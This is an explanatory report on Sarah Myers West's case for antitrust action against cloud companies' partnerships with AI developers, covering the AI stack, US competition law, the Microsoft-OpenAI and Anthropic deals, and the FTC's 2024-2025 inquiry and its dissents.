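# Sarah Myers West on antitrust action against AI partnerships and cloud dominance

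## Sarah Myers West and the antitrust tools she wants used

Sarah Myers West studies the technology industry and is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group founded in 2016. She formerly advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust (competition) law. Her central claim is that a few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control the development of artificial intelligence (AI) because developers depend on them for computing power, investment and partnerships. She wants competition authorities to break that control by changing the structure of the industry as well as prosecuting individual abuses.

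### Her career and her texts

Myers West (some publications list her under West) holds a master's degree and a doctorate in communication from the Annenberg School at the University of Southern California, although in her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* to a Senate subcommittee on 13 December 2023, she described her subject there as the economics of the tech industry. In a 2019 article she used the term "data capitalism" for the imbalance of information and power that arises when companies gather detailed traces of people's lives and profit from them. Her forthcoming book, *Tracing Code*, examines the origins of that business, according to the staff biography on the AI Now Institute's page *Sarah Myers West*. Her interest in antitrust grew out of this work on data and power, and her view of the law's purpose reflects it.

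Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced Myers West's appointment as senior adviser on AI on 19 November 2021, as Bloomberg Law reported in *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021). Meredith Whittaker and Amba Kak, two colleagues from AI Now, joined her; Kak is now the institute's other co-executive director. The FTC's announcement placed all three in an "informal AI Strategy Group". Myers West told the Senate that her job was to supply technical expertise for the agency's enforcement work on competition and consumer protection. The job gave her a close view of how the FTC works, but she had no vote in the commissioners' decisions about whom to sue.

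She had left the FTC by 17 April 2023, when she wrote *Competition authorities need to move fast and break up AI* for the Financial Times, with a contribution from Kak. The newspaper described her as a former adviser. She therefore had no official part in the FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships, which opened more than nine months later, on 25 January 2024. An AI partnership here means a deal in which a large cloud company gives an AI developer money or computing and receives rights such as equity, revenue or exclusivity, without buying the developer.

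She had, however, lobbied the agency from outside. In 2023 the FTC asked the public for comments on the cloud industry. That June, *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) urged the agency to "explore structural interventions" aimed at the largest cloud companies and their commercial AI models. Jai Vipra was then a research fellow at AI Now and Myers West its managing director. There is little reason to credit them with the inquiry, since Dutch, French and British regulators had all begun to study the cloud market by the summer of 2023, and the FTC had shown its own interest by asking for comments.

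Myers West makes her case mostly in co-written texts. She and Kak wrote *Confronting Tech Power*, AI Now's 2023 survey of the field, and Kate Brennan joined them for its successor, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). She worked with Vipra again on a September 2023 primer about computing power. Kak, Myers West and Whittaker wrote *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, which AI Now Institute's list of press articles dates to 5 December 2023. With David Gray Widder and Whittaker, she published *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* in *Nature* in 2024. She gave her Senate testimony on behalf of herself and Kak.

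In October 2023 she presented her own views to the International Competition Network, a forum of competition authorities. *AI Now Managing Director Sarah Myers West Gives Remarks* (2023) records her telling the officials that no issue in AI policy was more important than the concentration of power. The same few people recur across the bylines of these texts, and three of them were in the same FTC group. Agreement between two of the texts therefore reflects a single school of thought and adds little to the evidence in either.

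### The AI stack

The argument depends on seeing the AI industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. When an office worker asks the assistant in Microsoft Office to summarise a contract, the worker sees only the application, Office. Office sends the contract to a model, which in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4. The model runs in data centres that a cloud company owns and rents out. Microsoft's cloud business is Azure, and the largest is Amazon Web Services (AWS). The data centres do the calculations on specialised chips called graphics processing units, and Nvidia is the leading designer of them.

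The two lower layers together supply what the industry calls compute. Vipra and Myers West (2023) point out in *Computational Power and AI* that people use the word loosely, sometimes for the number of calculations a task requires and sometimes for the chips alone. Vipra and Myers West mostly use it for the whole system, including the software that makes the chips usable and the servers, cabling and cooling that let thousands of them work together. In this report, compute means the chips, software and data-centre capacity needed to train and run AI models. The broad definition matters to their case because including data centres makes the cloud companies potential antitrust targets as well as Nvidia, which would be the obvious target if compute meant only chips.

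Some companies operate at several layers, which economists call vertical integration. Google rents out cloud capacity, trains its own models and sells applications built on them, and by 2023 it was also designing chips for its own use, as were Amazon and Microsoft. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, described the industry in much the same way at an event AI Now co-hosted in November 2023, two months before the inquiry began. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Supply Chain*, he said big technology companies owned or controlled most of the resources at every level, from semiconductors to the user interface.

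Myers West concentrates on the cloud layer. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes it as an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, in which high capital costs keep newcomers out. Customers also face lock-in, meaning that switching suppliers costs too much to be practical. The largest sellers are called hyperscalers.

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% from a year earlier. The figures are the latest from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm.

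| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

Together, the three hyperscalers held 61% of the market, down from 62% a year earlier, as Google's gain nearly offset the other two companies' losses. Recent arrivals with smaller shares include SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI earlier in the year and has 3%, and the AI developer Anthropic, which has 2%. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

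These numbers cover uses such as a retailer's stock database as well as the training of large models, so they do not measure concentration in AI compute specifically. Amazon has about a quarter of the market, and US courts have seldom found monopoly power in a company with less than half. An agency bringing an antitrust case against a cloud provider would have to either persuade a judge that the relevant market is narrower than "cloud" or rely on a part of the law that does not require a monopoly.

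### What US antitrust law can do

The Federal Trade Commission describes three core federal antitrust statutes in a public guide. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, such as a pact between rivals to fix prices. It also prohibits monopolisation, which in practice means winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting out competitors. Being a monopoly is not an offence in itself. Courts have long held that the ban on restraints covers only unreasonable ones. Price-fixing is almost always illegal, but a court would normally conduct a full inquiry into the effects of an exclusive supply contract between a cloud company and a model developer, and the companies could defend the contract as good for customers.

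Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The word "may" lets an agency act on a forecast, before any damage has occurred. The section covers purchases of part of a company's shares as well as full takeovers. The act also restricts interlocking directorates, where one person helps to run two competing companies.

The FTC Act, also of 1914, created the agency and bans "unfair methods of competition". Any violation of the Sherman Act also violates this act, which extends to some harmful practices that the older law does not clearly cover. Only the FTC can enforce it. For Myers West's purposes this is the most flexible of the three, but its vagueness also makes it easier for a company to argue in court that the ban does not apply to it.

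A later law, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, requires companies planning a large acquisition to notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. The waiting period is normally 30 days, as Lewis Rice notes in *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026). The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* puts the minimum deal value for 2026 at $133.9 million. Between that figure and $535.5 million, companies generally have to file only if they are big enough themselves; above $535.5 million, their size doesn't matter. The thresholds determine who has to file, not which deals are legal, so an agency can challenge a smaller deal that nobody had to report.

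People disagree about what these laws are supposed to protect. The FTC's guide says their objective is to protect "the process of competition for the benefit of consumers". Myers West told the Senate that one of the principles behind them is that too much economic power in too few hands harms democracy. Under the guide's view, an agency needs to show that the hyperscalers' position leads to higher prices, worse products or less innovation, and courts mostly ask for this kind of proof. Myers West sees a whole industry's dependence on three companies as already much of the problem.

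Her proposals draw on four different kinds of government action, which are easy to confuse in news coverage.

| Action | How it starts | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Study | The FTC uses Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to compel companies to supply information, without accusing them of breaking the law | A report, which obliges no company to change anything |
| Enforcement case | An agency accuses a company of a violation and has to prove it | An order to stop the conduct or, more rarely, to sell part of the business |
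| Merger review | Companies plan an acquisition that meets legal tests such as size | Approval, a settlement with conditions, or a lawsuit to block the deal |
| Legislation | Congress passes a new law | A rule for every company it covers, with no need to prove harm each time |

The FTC's January 2024 inquiry was a study, intended to build the agency's understanding of the deals, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024). In June 2023, Vipra and Myers West had asked for more than a study. They wanted enforcement cases over restrictive licences and over tying and bundling, in which a seller makes customers take one product to get another.

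She told a Senate subcommittee that the Sherman, Clayton and FTC Acts already apply to anticompetitive uses of AI, and that the agencies mainly needed more resources to enforce them. But she thought that cases arrive too late. "We have to stop playing whack a mole", she said, and she asked for clear prohibitions that would apply in advance. She cited two bills as instructive. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have restricted self-preferencing, in which a platform owner favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on the platform. The AMERICA Act would have made the largest digital advertising companies give up some of their businesses. The bills' sponsors, Amy Klobuchar and Mike Lee, were the subcommittee's senior Democrat and senior Republican.

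Neither bill dealt with cloud computing, and most of the testimony concerned companies that use algorithms to set prices and wages. The testimony is good evidence of which legal tools she prefers, but weaker evidence that those tools would work on the AI stack. She and her co-authors make their proposals for the AI stack in other texts, including proposals to separate cloud companies from model developers.

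### Why a partnership can escape merger review

If a cloud company buys all the shares of an AI developer for $10 billion, it must notify the government and wait, and the agencies can demand documents and go to court before the ownership changes. Suppose it instead commits the $10 billion over several years, much of it as credit for the developer to spend in the cloud company's data centres, in return for a minority share of the developer's future profits and a promise to train its models only there. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers acquisitions of voting shares, assets and control over businesses that have no shares. A contract to supply computing is none of these, and a minority claim on profits generally isn't either. The companies may therefore have nothing to file, even though the developer could end up nearly as dependent as a subsidiary.

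Whether a deal requires notification depends on its details. A cloud company that took $200 million of voting stock as part of the same arrangement might well have to notify, whatever the press release called it. Lawyers can design the deal to avoid this. The AI Now Institute's *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage* lists some of the ways: taking a share of profits instead of equity, presenting the investment as purely financial, or hiring the developer's staff without buying the company.

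Another device on that list depends on timing. Many merger regimes outside the United States apply a test of whether a deal changes who controls or influences a company. An investor that already gained influence through a small first investment can argue that a much larger second one changes nothing, and that the authority has missed its chance. AI Now attributes this defence to Microsoft over its stake in OpenAI. It is a decent legal argument because the test is for a change in formal control, and a company can become much more dependent on an investor without one. Kak, Myers West and Whittaker made a related point in a December 2023 passage quoted in The Nation's *Silicon Landlords*. Microsoft had by then obtained a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board, but they thought its true leverage lay elsewhere.

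A partnership that escapes merger review is still subject to antitrust law. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers any shares that change hands, and the Sherman and FTC Acts cover exclusive terms in a contract. But the government loses advance notice and the power to make the companies wait. It may have to judge a deal years after the money has moved, and it first has to find out what the contract says. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information that included their agreements. By then, the investments under study came to more than $19 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft Face FTC Inquiry on AI Partners* (2024).

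## How cloud companies gain power over AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic made deals with much larger companies because they needed more compute than they could afford to build. Myers West argues that this need gives cloud companies power over AI developers. Larger models need more compute, and few companies can supply it, so a new developer has to deal with one of them. The same companies control many of the routes to customers, and a developer that depends on a supplier for both compute and access to customers will tend to do what the supplier wants. There is good evidence for the early steps of this argument. The dispute is mostly about how much influence the dependence produces, and whether that influence has outlasted the exclusive contracts of 2023.

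### Why developers need a cloud company

*Computational Power and AI*, a September 2023 primer by Vipra and Myers West, starts from the finding that AI models generally improve as they grow. They cited estimates that the compute used in large-scale models had doubled about every ten months since 2015. The final training run of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost between $500,000 and $4.6 million. They thought the full cost of training GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably more than $100 million, because a developer also pays for trial and error before the final run.

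Answering users' questions, which the industry calls inference, also takes compute. A single answer costs very little, but hundreds of millions can cost more than training did, so a developer needs more compute as it becomes more successful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that the company was so short of chips that "the less people that use the tool, the better".

Most start-ups could not realistically buy the hardware outright. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard for training large models, cost $300,000 to $400,000, and training can take thousands of chips. Only TSMC in Taiwan could make the H100, and the waiting list was long. Training a large model on older chips would have cost at least 33 times as much. A start-up would also have needed data centres and engineers with scarce, largely unwritten knowledge of how to run them. Most therefore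 took cloud credits or signed some other contract with a large technology company. The alternative was to build on a model that someone else hosted, and the hosts had cloud partners of their own.

The 2023 prices are small compared with more recent spending. "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", a chapter by Brennan, Kak and Myers West in the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend about $300 billion on data centres and related infrastructure in 2025. OpenAI has agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). These sums cover far more than training one model, so they aren't directly comparable with the figure for GPT-4, but a new company couldn't raise anything close to them without a very large backer.

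Any developer working at a meaningful scale will depend on resources that a few firms hold, Myers West said in a remark reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *How Big Tech is co-opting the rising stars of artificial intelligence*, and "there really isn't a path out of it". She was slightly more cautious in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Sarah Myers West*, written after her December 2023 Senate testimony, where she said that new entrants "as a rule" must establish "some kind of relationship" with a bigger player. That claim is easier to defend, but it is broad enough to cover both a start-up that rents servers from Amazon by the hour and can leave at the end of the month, and OpenAI, which could not have done so in 2023.

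The chip shortage also caused problems for the hyperscalers. Vipra and Myers West report that Microsoft was rationing hardware among its own teams in 2023 and had discussed sharing servers with Oracle. Some observers thought Nvidia was holding back chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were designing competing ones, and sending more to small cloud firms. One of these was CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner that got early access to Nvidia's H100 chip and then an investment from the company. Vipra and Myers West reasonably treat this as more evidence of concentration. It also means that Nvidia, the hyperscalers' chip supplier, had the power and the motive to create competitors for them.

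### Whether AI has to be built this way

Myers West argues that AI development does not have to demand ever more compute. "There are many different ways of building AI", she told the New Republic in December 2024, in comments that appear in the AI Now Institute's *What if tech execs don’t really need all these data centers*. She thought it was no coincidence that the industry had settled on the largest scale during a decade when companies with cloud businesses dominated the leading labs. The 2023 primer supports this with the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. Companies that have already paid for those machines have a reason to favour research that uses them.

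This is probably part of the explanation. But larger models also worked better, as the primer acknowledges, and OpenAI bet on scale without owning a cloud business.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest, using a fraction of the compute. If good models no longer needed so much compute, suppliers might have less power over developers. The AI Now Institute's 2025 chapter gave two reasons to doubt this. First, newer reasoning methods use a lot of compute while answering, even if training takes less. Second, when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

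The chapter concludes that cloud companies benefit if compute stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if it becomes plentiful, because their costs fall. That may well be right about profits, but the 2023 argument was that scarcity gave these companies their power. If they benefit either way, their power must have another source, most likely their hold over customers.

### From dependence to influence

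A developer that starts with one cloud company tends to build its software around that company's tools, so moving becomes more expensive over time. Free credits speed this up. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes how they steer start-ups and academics towards particular uses, such as building applications on models that the large company owns. Investments can also tie developers to a cloud company's technology. When Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic pledged to use Amazon's Trainium chip. Software tuned for one kind of chip usually needs work before it runs well on another.

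Cloud companies also have ways to reach customers that AI developers need. Microsoft sells software to a large share of the world's offices, Google has its search engine, and Amazon runs a marketplace where businesses choose among AI models without leaving its cloud. Kak told the Financial Times in March 2024 that the contest would depend on infrastructure and access to the consumer, not on who had the best model, according to a list of press coverage kept by the AI Now Institute. OpenAI is the big exception, since it won ChatGPT's users directly. A developer that sells mainly to businesses has more reason to offer its models on the clouds where those businesses already keep their data.

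Vipra and Myers West associate two wider harms with this arrangement. The first is a single point of failure, because if many products run on one company's infrastructure, one fault can stop them all. The second is what AI Now calls toxic competition, a race to release products before they are ready for widespread use. According to the primer, cloud companies join this race to protect their dominant position and to find enough use for the hardware they have already spent heavily on.

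There is plenty of evidence that AI companies are in a race, but much less that concentration causes it. Companies in crowded markets also rush products out, and breaking up the largest players might just add competitors. Myers West was still making the complaint in September 2026, when she told Al Jazeera that nobody benefits from "an unregulated sector that's engaged in the race to the bottom", according to the AI Now Institute's press page. She attributed the problem there to a lack of regulation. Safety rules might slow such a race without changing who owns the data centres.

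### Microsoft and OpenAI up to the board crisis

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Vipra and Myers West say it adopted a for-profit structure because compute was expensive and it was short of cash after Elon Musk, a co-founder, left. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), and committed another $10 billion in January 2023. OpenAI got computing at a fraction of the usual price. In return, it promised to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, gave Microsoft a share of its future revenue and licensed its models exclusively to Microsoft. Much of Microsoft's investment would therefore come back as payment for Azure, an arrangement the FTC later examined.

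On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman without warning. By Monday he was due to join Microsoft and OpenAI's staff were in revolt against the board, according to Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023). Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow him. Within days Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had fired him were gone.

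In *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, published in MIT Technology Review on 5 December, Kak, Myers West and Whittaker wrote that Microsoft had exerted "quiet but firm dominance" over OpenAI, and that the episode proved their case about such deals. They expected other small companies to notice what happens when a big firm they depend on "decides to flex", and to comply.

"Dominance" overstates Microsoft's power over OpenAI. A company that controls another can stop it from firing its chief executive, or at least hears about the plan first. By the three authors' own account, OpenAI's decision to fire its own apparently took Microsoft by surprise. At the end of November, *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) relayed reports that the new board would have no seat for Microsoft or any other investor. Microsoft later got only a non-voting seat, which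 it gave up the following July.

Microsoft did have the power to make the board's decision ruinous for OpenAI. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave for a company that already had the chips and a licence to the models they had built. Without the partnership, that threat would have been much weaker, so the partnership gave Microsoft a lot of bargaining power. It is hard to say how much of the outcome to credit to Microsoft, though, because Altman and most of the employees wanted the same thing Microsoft did. The crisis doesn't show what would have happened if Microsoft and OpenAI's management had disagreed.

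### The end of exclusivity

Microsoft and OpenAI wanted different things in 2025. OpenAI wanted more computing than Microsoft was providing, and it wanted to become a more conventional company that could raise money from investors. In January, Microsoft let it use other clouds for new capacity. The AI Now Institute noted in June that Microsoft could still effectively block the conversion. OpenAI also had leverage, because its board could invoke a clause to cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most advanced technology.

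Microsoft and OpenAI reached an agreement in October 2025. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shareholders and a stated social purpose. Microsoft received about 27% of it and gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, while OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft had to bargain with OpenAI in a way that a parent company would not with its subsidiary, but it had enough leverage to win very large concessions in exchange for giving OpenAI more freedom.

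In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their partnership again. *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026) sets out the new terms, which the table compares with the earlier ones.

| Term | November 2023 | June 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosting | Azure only | Other clouds can supply computing, but outside developers reach the models through Azure | Any cloud, with products shipping first on Azure |
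| Microsoft's licence to the models | Exclusive | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments from revenue | A share | 20% | The same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI already had deals with Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud before the April announcement, as Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. So one can argue that the worry about independence is out of date. OpenAI, the best-known captive developer, now buys from all three hyperscalers and from Oracle, and can sell its products through any of them. If one supplier raises prices or makes demands, OpenAI can move at least some of its work to another.

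Before the last restrictions ended, AI Now wrote in its 2025 chapter that partnerships were moving from exclusivity to "mutual dependence", and that the gains would still go to the owners of infrastructure. Revenue figures so far support this. Citing Microsoft's annual filing, Prior (2026) reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that the company recorded $24.1 billion from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. For the quarter Microsoft reported in October, after exclusivity had ended, 24matins put the figure at $10 billion, nearly 11% of the company's revenue. That is about two-thirds more than the average quarter of the year before.

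Microsoft does not disclose its margin on this business, so its revenue doesn't show how much profit it makes. Even a large profit wouldn't by itself give Microsoft control over AI developers, just as a power company that earns more when a factory expands can't use this to choose what the factory makes. Microsoft and OpenAI also depend on each other. In *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, Corden (2026) estimates from Microsoft's filings that about 70% of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June. Microsoft could badly hurt OpenAI by cutting it off, but doing so would seriously damage Microsoft's own finances.

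Myers West's argument about vertical integration has held up best. Microsoft is still OpenAI's main cloud supplier and a major shareholder, and it now competes with OpenAI more directly. Sweezy (2026) reports in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft had its own frontier models by June 2026. It can put them into Office and Azure, where OpenAI also wants to sell. Ending exclusivity gave OpenAI alternatives to Microsoft but did not remove this conflict of interest. Alastair Woolcock, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive that the next phase of competition would depend more on alliances, compute and distribution than on ownership. Kak, Myers West and Whittaker made a similar argument in 2023, though Woolcock did not present it as a problem.

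### New suppliers and circular deals

Myers West discussed the newer deals in late September 2025 on Computer Says Maybe, a podcast about technology and politics. Oracle, OpenAI and the Japanese investment firm SoftBank were building Stargate, a chain of data centres for OpenAI that she put at $400 billion. Nvidia had just announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as the new data centres opened.

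She compared the Nvidia deal to "round-tripping", an accounting term for money that leaves a company and comes back looking like a sale. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI spends it on leasing Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports more business and OpenAI has its chips, but no outside customer has paid for anything. She said it was an open question whether the arrangement was legal.

The comparison is only partly useful, because nothing of value changes hands in a pure round trip, whereas OpenAI gets working chips and can sell what they produce. Whether the deal makes sense depends on whether customers pay for the products, and Myers West was sure that businesses would not. In the traditional business market, she said, "nobody finds this stuff very useful at all". She cited a Census Bureau report that many businesses were slowing their adoption of AI, and an MIT report that many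 found it less useful than they had expected. Neither report shows that AI has no customers. In the same conversation she put OpenAI's revenue at $12 billion, which was far too little to pay for the planned data centres but means that some customers were paying.

Her account of how the suppliers depend on one another was better supported. Oracle had less cash than Amazon or Google and was turning to private lenders to pay for its data centres. CoreWeave borrowed against its Nvidia chips and earned much of its revenue by selling spare capacity to Microsoft, one of the companies it was supposed to compete with. Even if a developer spreads its work across Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave, a decision by Microsoft or Nvidia could affect all three suppliers at once.

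### Anthropic's several clouds

Anthropic has taken money from all three hyperscalers. Amazon invested another $4 billion in November 2024, and Google added $1 billion in January 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Because the three compete, none can easily dictate terms to a developer that already works with the other two. The same month, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for its own data centres. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West thought building such infrastructure from scratch was too expensive for a start-up. It still is for nearly everyone, but a large enough developer can now plan to supply some of its own compute.

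These commitments also show that the need for compute has barely eased. Anthropic has promised to spend six times as much on Azure as the maximum Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic, so, as with OpenAI, the cloud company is due to receive more money than it provides.

How much this burdens Anthropic depends on its sales. Anthropic will be one of the most valuable customers any cloud company has if its sales keep growing, and should be able to bargain for better terms. But if sales stall, it may have to ask for easier terms from the three hyperscalers that supply it, which are also its investors and competitors.

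## What the FTC inquiry found and what regulators did

On 25 January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to hand over the contracts behind three AI partnerships. A year later, its staff published findings that confirmed much of what Myers West and her colleagues had inferred about the terms of such deals. The staff did not try to determine whether the deals harmed competition, and the FTC has announced no case over them. British and European regulators looked at many of the same deals and mostly concluded that merger law didn't apply to them.

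### What the FTC asked

The orders went to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which were the largest such deals on public record. The commissioners voted 3-0 to send the orders and gave the companies 45 days to respond, according to the FTC's announcement.

Each company had to supply its agreements, including any side letters, and explain why it had made the deal. It also had to describe its influence over its partner, including over decisions about prices, product launches and hiring. The FTC wanted the analyses of the deal's effect on competition that senior managers had seen, and their documents since January 2022 about exclusivity, privileged access and the supply of compute to other developers. It also asked what the companies had told other governments.

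The question about influence mattered most for Myers West's argument, because she holds that a supplier can have power over a developer without owning voting shares. But the FTC sent orders only to the parties to the deals, not to start-ups that had failed to get chips or cloud companies that had lost a customer. The FTC could therefore learn what the contracts allowed and what executives thought of them, but much less about what happened to everyone else.

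### The terms of the deals

The FTC released *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report by its technology staff, on 17 January 2025. The staff had to protect the companies' secrets, so they blacked out many passages and often attributed a term to "at least one" partnership without saying which. The three deals therefore may not all have contained every term. The sums in the table come from public sources.

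| Partnership | Hyperscaler's investment | Developer's promised spending on that hyperscaler's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the second $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

In return for their money, Amazon and Google got non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft got a right to some of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. Press reports said the deals also gave the hyperscalers part of the developers' revenue, including revenue from the developers' direct sales to customers. In some internal documents, the companies treated a full takeover as a possibility, while in others they were less receptive to the idea.

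The rights to influence decisions were weaker. At least one hyperscaler's executives could consult with or advise the developer, and at least one contract required advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had held a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board, and one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The FTC staff noted that the hyperscalers varied in how far they used their rights, but gave no example of one overruling its partner.

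The parity terms were more restrictive. Under at least one contract, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its investor's cloud as good as the ones it sold directly. It could not release a new model through its own service first, or keep a much better model there to attract customers. Such a developer can still compete with its investor on price or support, but not by offering a better model, which is what customers want most.

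The hyperscalers also learned a lot about companies they competed with. At least one received weekly revenue trends from its partner, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could spend most of their time working with the other, and one company called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One hyperscaler described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. This is some of the best evidence for Myers West's worry about vertical integration, since it shows a supplier planning to use what it learned from a customer to compete in that customer's market.

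The developers also benefited from these terms, which gave them discounted computing, help from the hyperscalers' engineers, a say in the design of new chips and a route to business customers. The staff could not tell whether a developer could have got the money and the compute without accepting the other terms.

### How an investment comes back as cloud spending

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for a developer's promise to spend much of an investment on the investor's own cloud. In an invented example, Northcloud, a cloud company, pays $4 billion for non-voting shares in Larkspur, an AI developer. Larkspur promises to spend $3 billion of that money on Northcloud's servers over three years. Northcloud spends $1.8 billion on electricity, equipment and staff for those servers.

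Northcloud has paid out $5.8 billion and received $3 billion back, so its shares in Larkspur have cost it $2.8 billion instead of $4 billion. It can also report the $3 billion as cloud sales. Larkspur has three years of computing and $1 billion left for salaries and other costs. It has given up some of its future profits and will find it hard to leave Northcloud, because its software now runs on Northcloud's systems. If Larkspur fails at the end of the three years, Northcloud loses $2.8 billion but can rent the servers to someone else. One of the hyperscalers in the study made a similar point about resale in its documents.

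Northcloud gets the shares at a discount only if the servers would otherwise have stood idle. If other customers would have paid $3 billion for them, Northcloud has given up those sales, and the shares have cost it the full $4 billion. The second case was probably closer to the situation in 2024, when Microsoft and Amazon told investors they had less AI capacity than customers wanted. In a shortage, the hyperscaler mainly gains a large customer committed for years, along with the rights and information in the rest of the contract.

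At least one company had said publicly that its investment and its partner's cloud commitment were separate and handled by different teams. FTC staff found documents suggesting that more than one company saw the two as linked. One hyperscaler listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership.

### The risks, and the two dissents

Section 5 of the staff report covers "areas to watch". One is that a hyperscaler might hold back compute from its partner's rivals. The staff quoted a 2023 document in which a hyperscaler wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods. The document is evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show that the company deliberately favoured its partner. The staff also said the partnerships might concentrate scarce engineering talent in a few firms.

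Another risk is that AI developers become locked in to one cloud provider. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Chips can make switching harder, because Amazon and Google offer the ones they design only through their own clouds. A developer that has tuned its models for Amazon's Trainium chip has to change both chip and cloud if it leaves. The staff's remaining concern was that hyperscalers could use their partners' confidential information to build rival products.

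All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from Section 5. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson accepted the description of the deals and thought that Congress and the public deserved to see it. He objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and told readers to skip Section 5 or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He pointed out that the staff themselves had said that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope.

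In her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared these concerns. She said the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had significant roles in shaping AI markets. For future work, she suggested examining whether contracts between such companies might restrict free speech in consumer products.

Ferguson was right that the study could not show harm to competition. His word "speculation" is less fair to the parts of Section 5 that rest on company documents, such as the part about start-ups. In the same statement, he called AI perhaps the most significant challenge to the largest technology companies' dominance, and he wanted the FTC to make sure that those companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken that challenge. Myers West could have agreed with this. Ferguson became chair of the FTC three days after the statement,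 on 20 January 2025.

### What Myers West said

Myers West appears to have made no public statement about the inquiry when it opened or when the report appeared. Her closest comments are in Bloomberg Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence's Antitrust Concerns* (2024), a podcast interview recorded on 19 July 2024 and released on 12 August. The companies were still sending documents to the FTC at the time. She described the type of deal the inquiry covered but never mentioned the inquiry itself.

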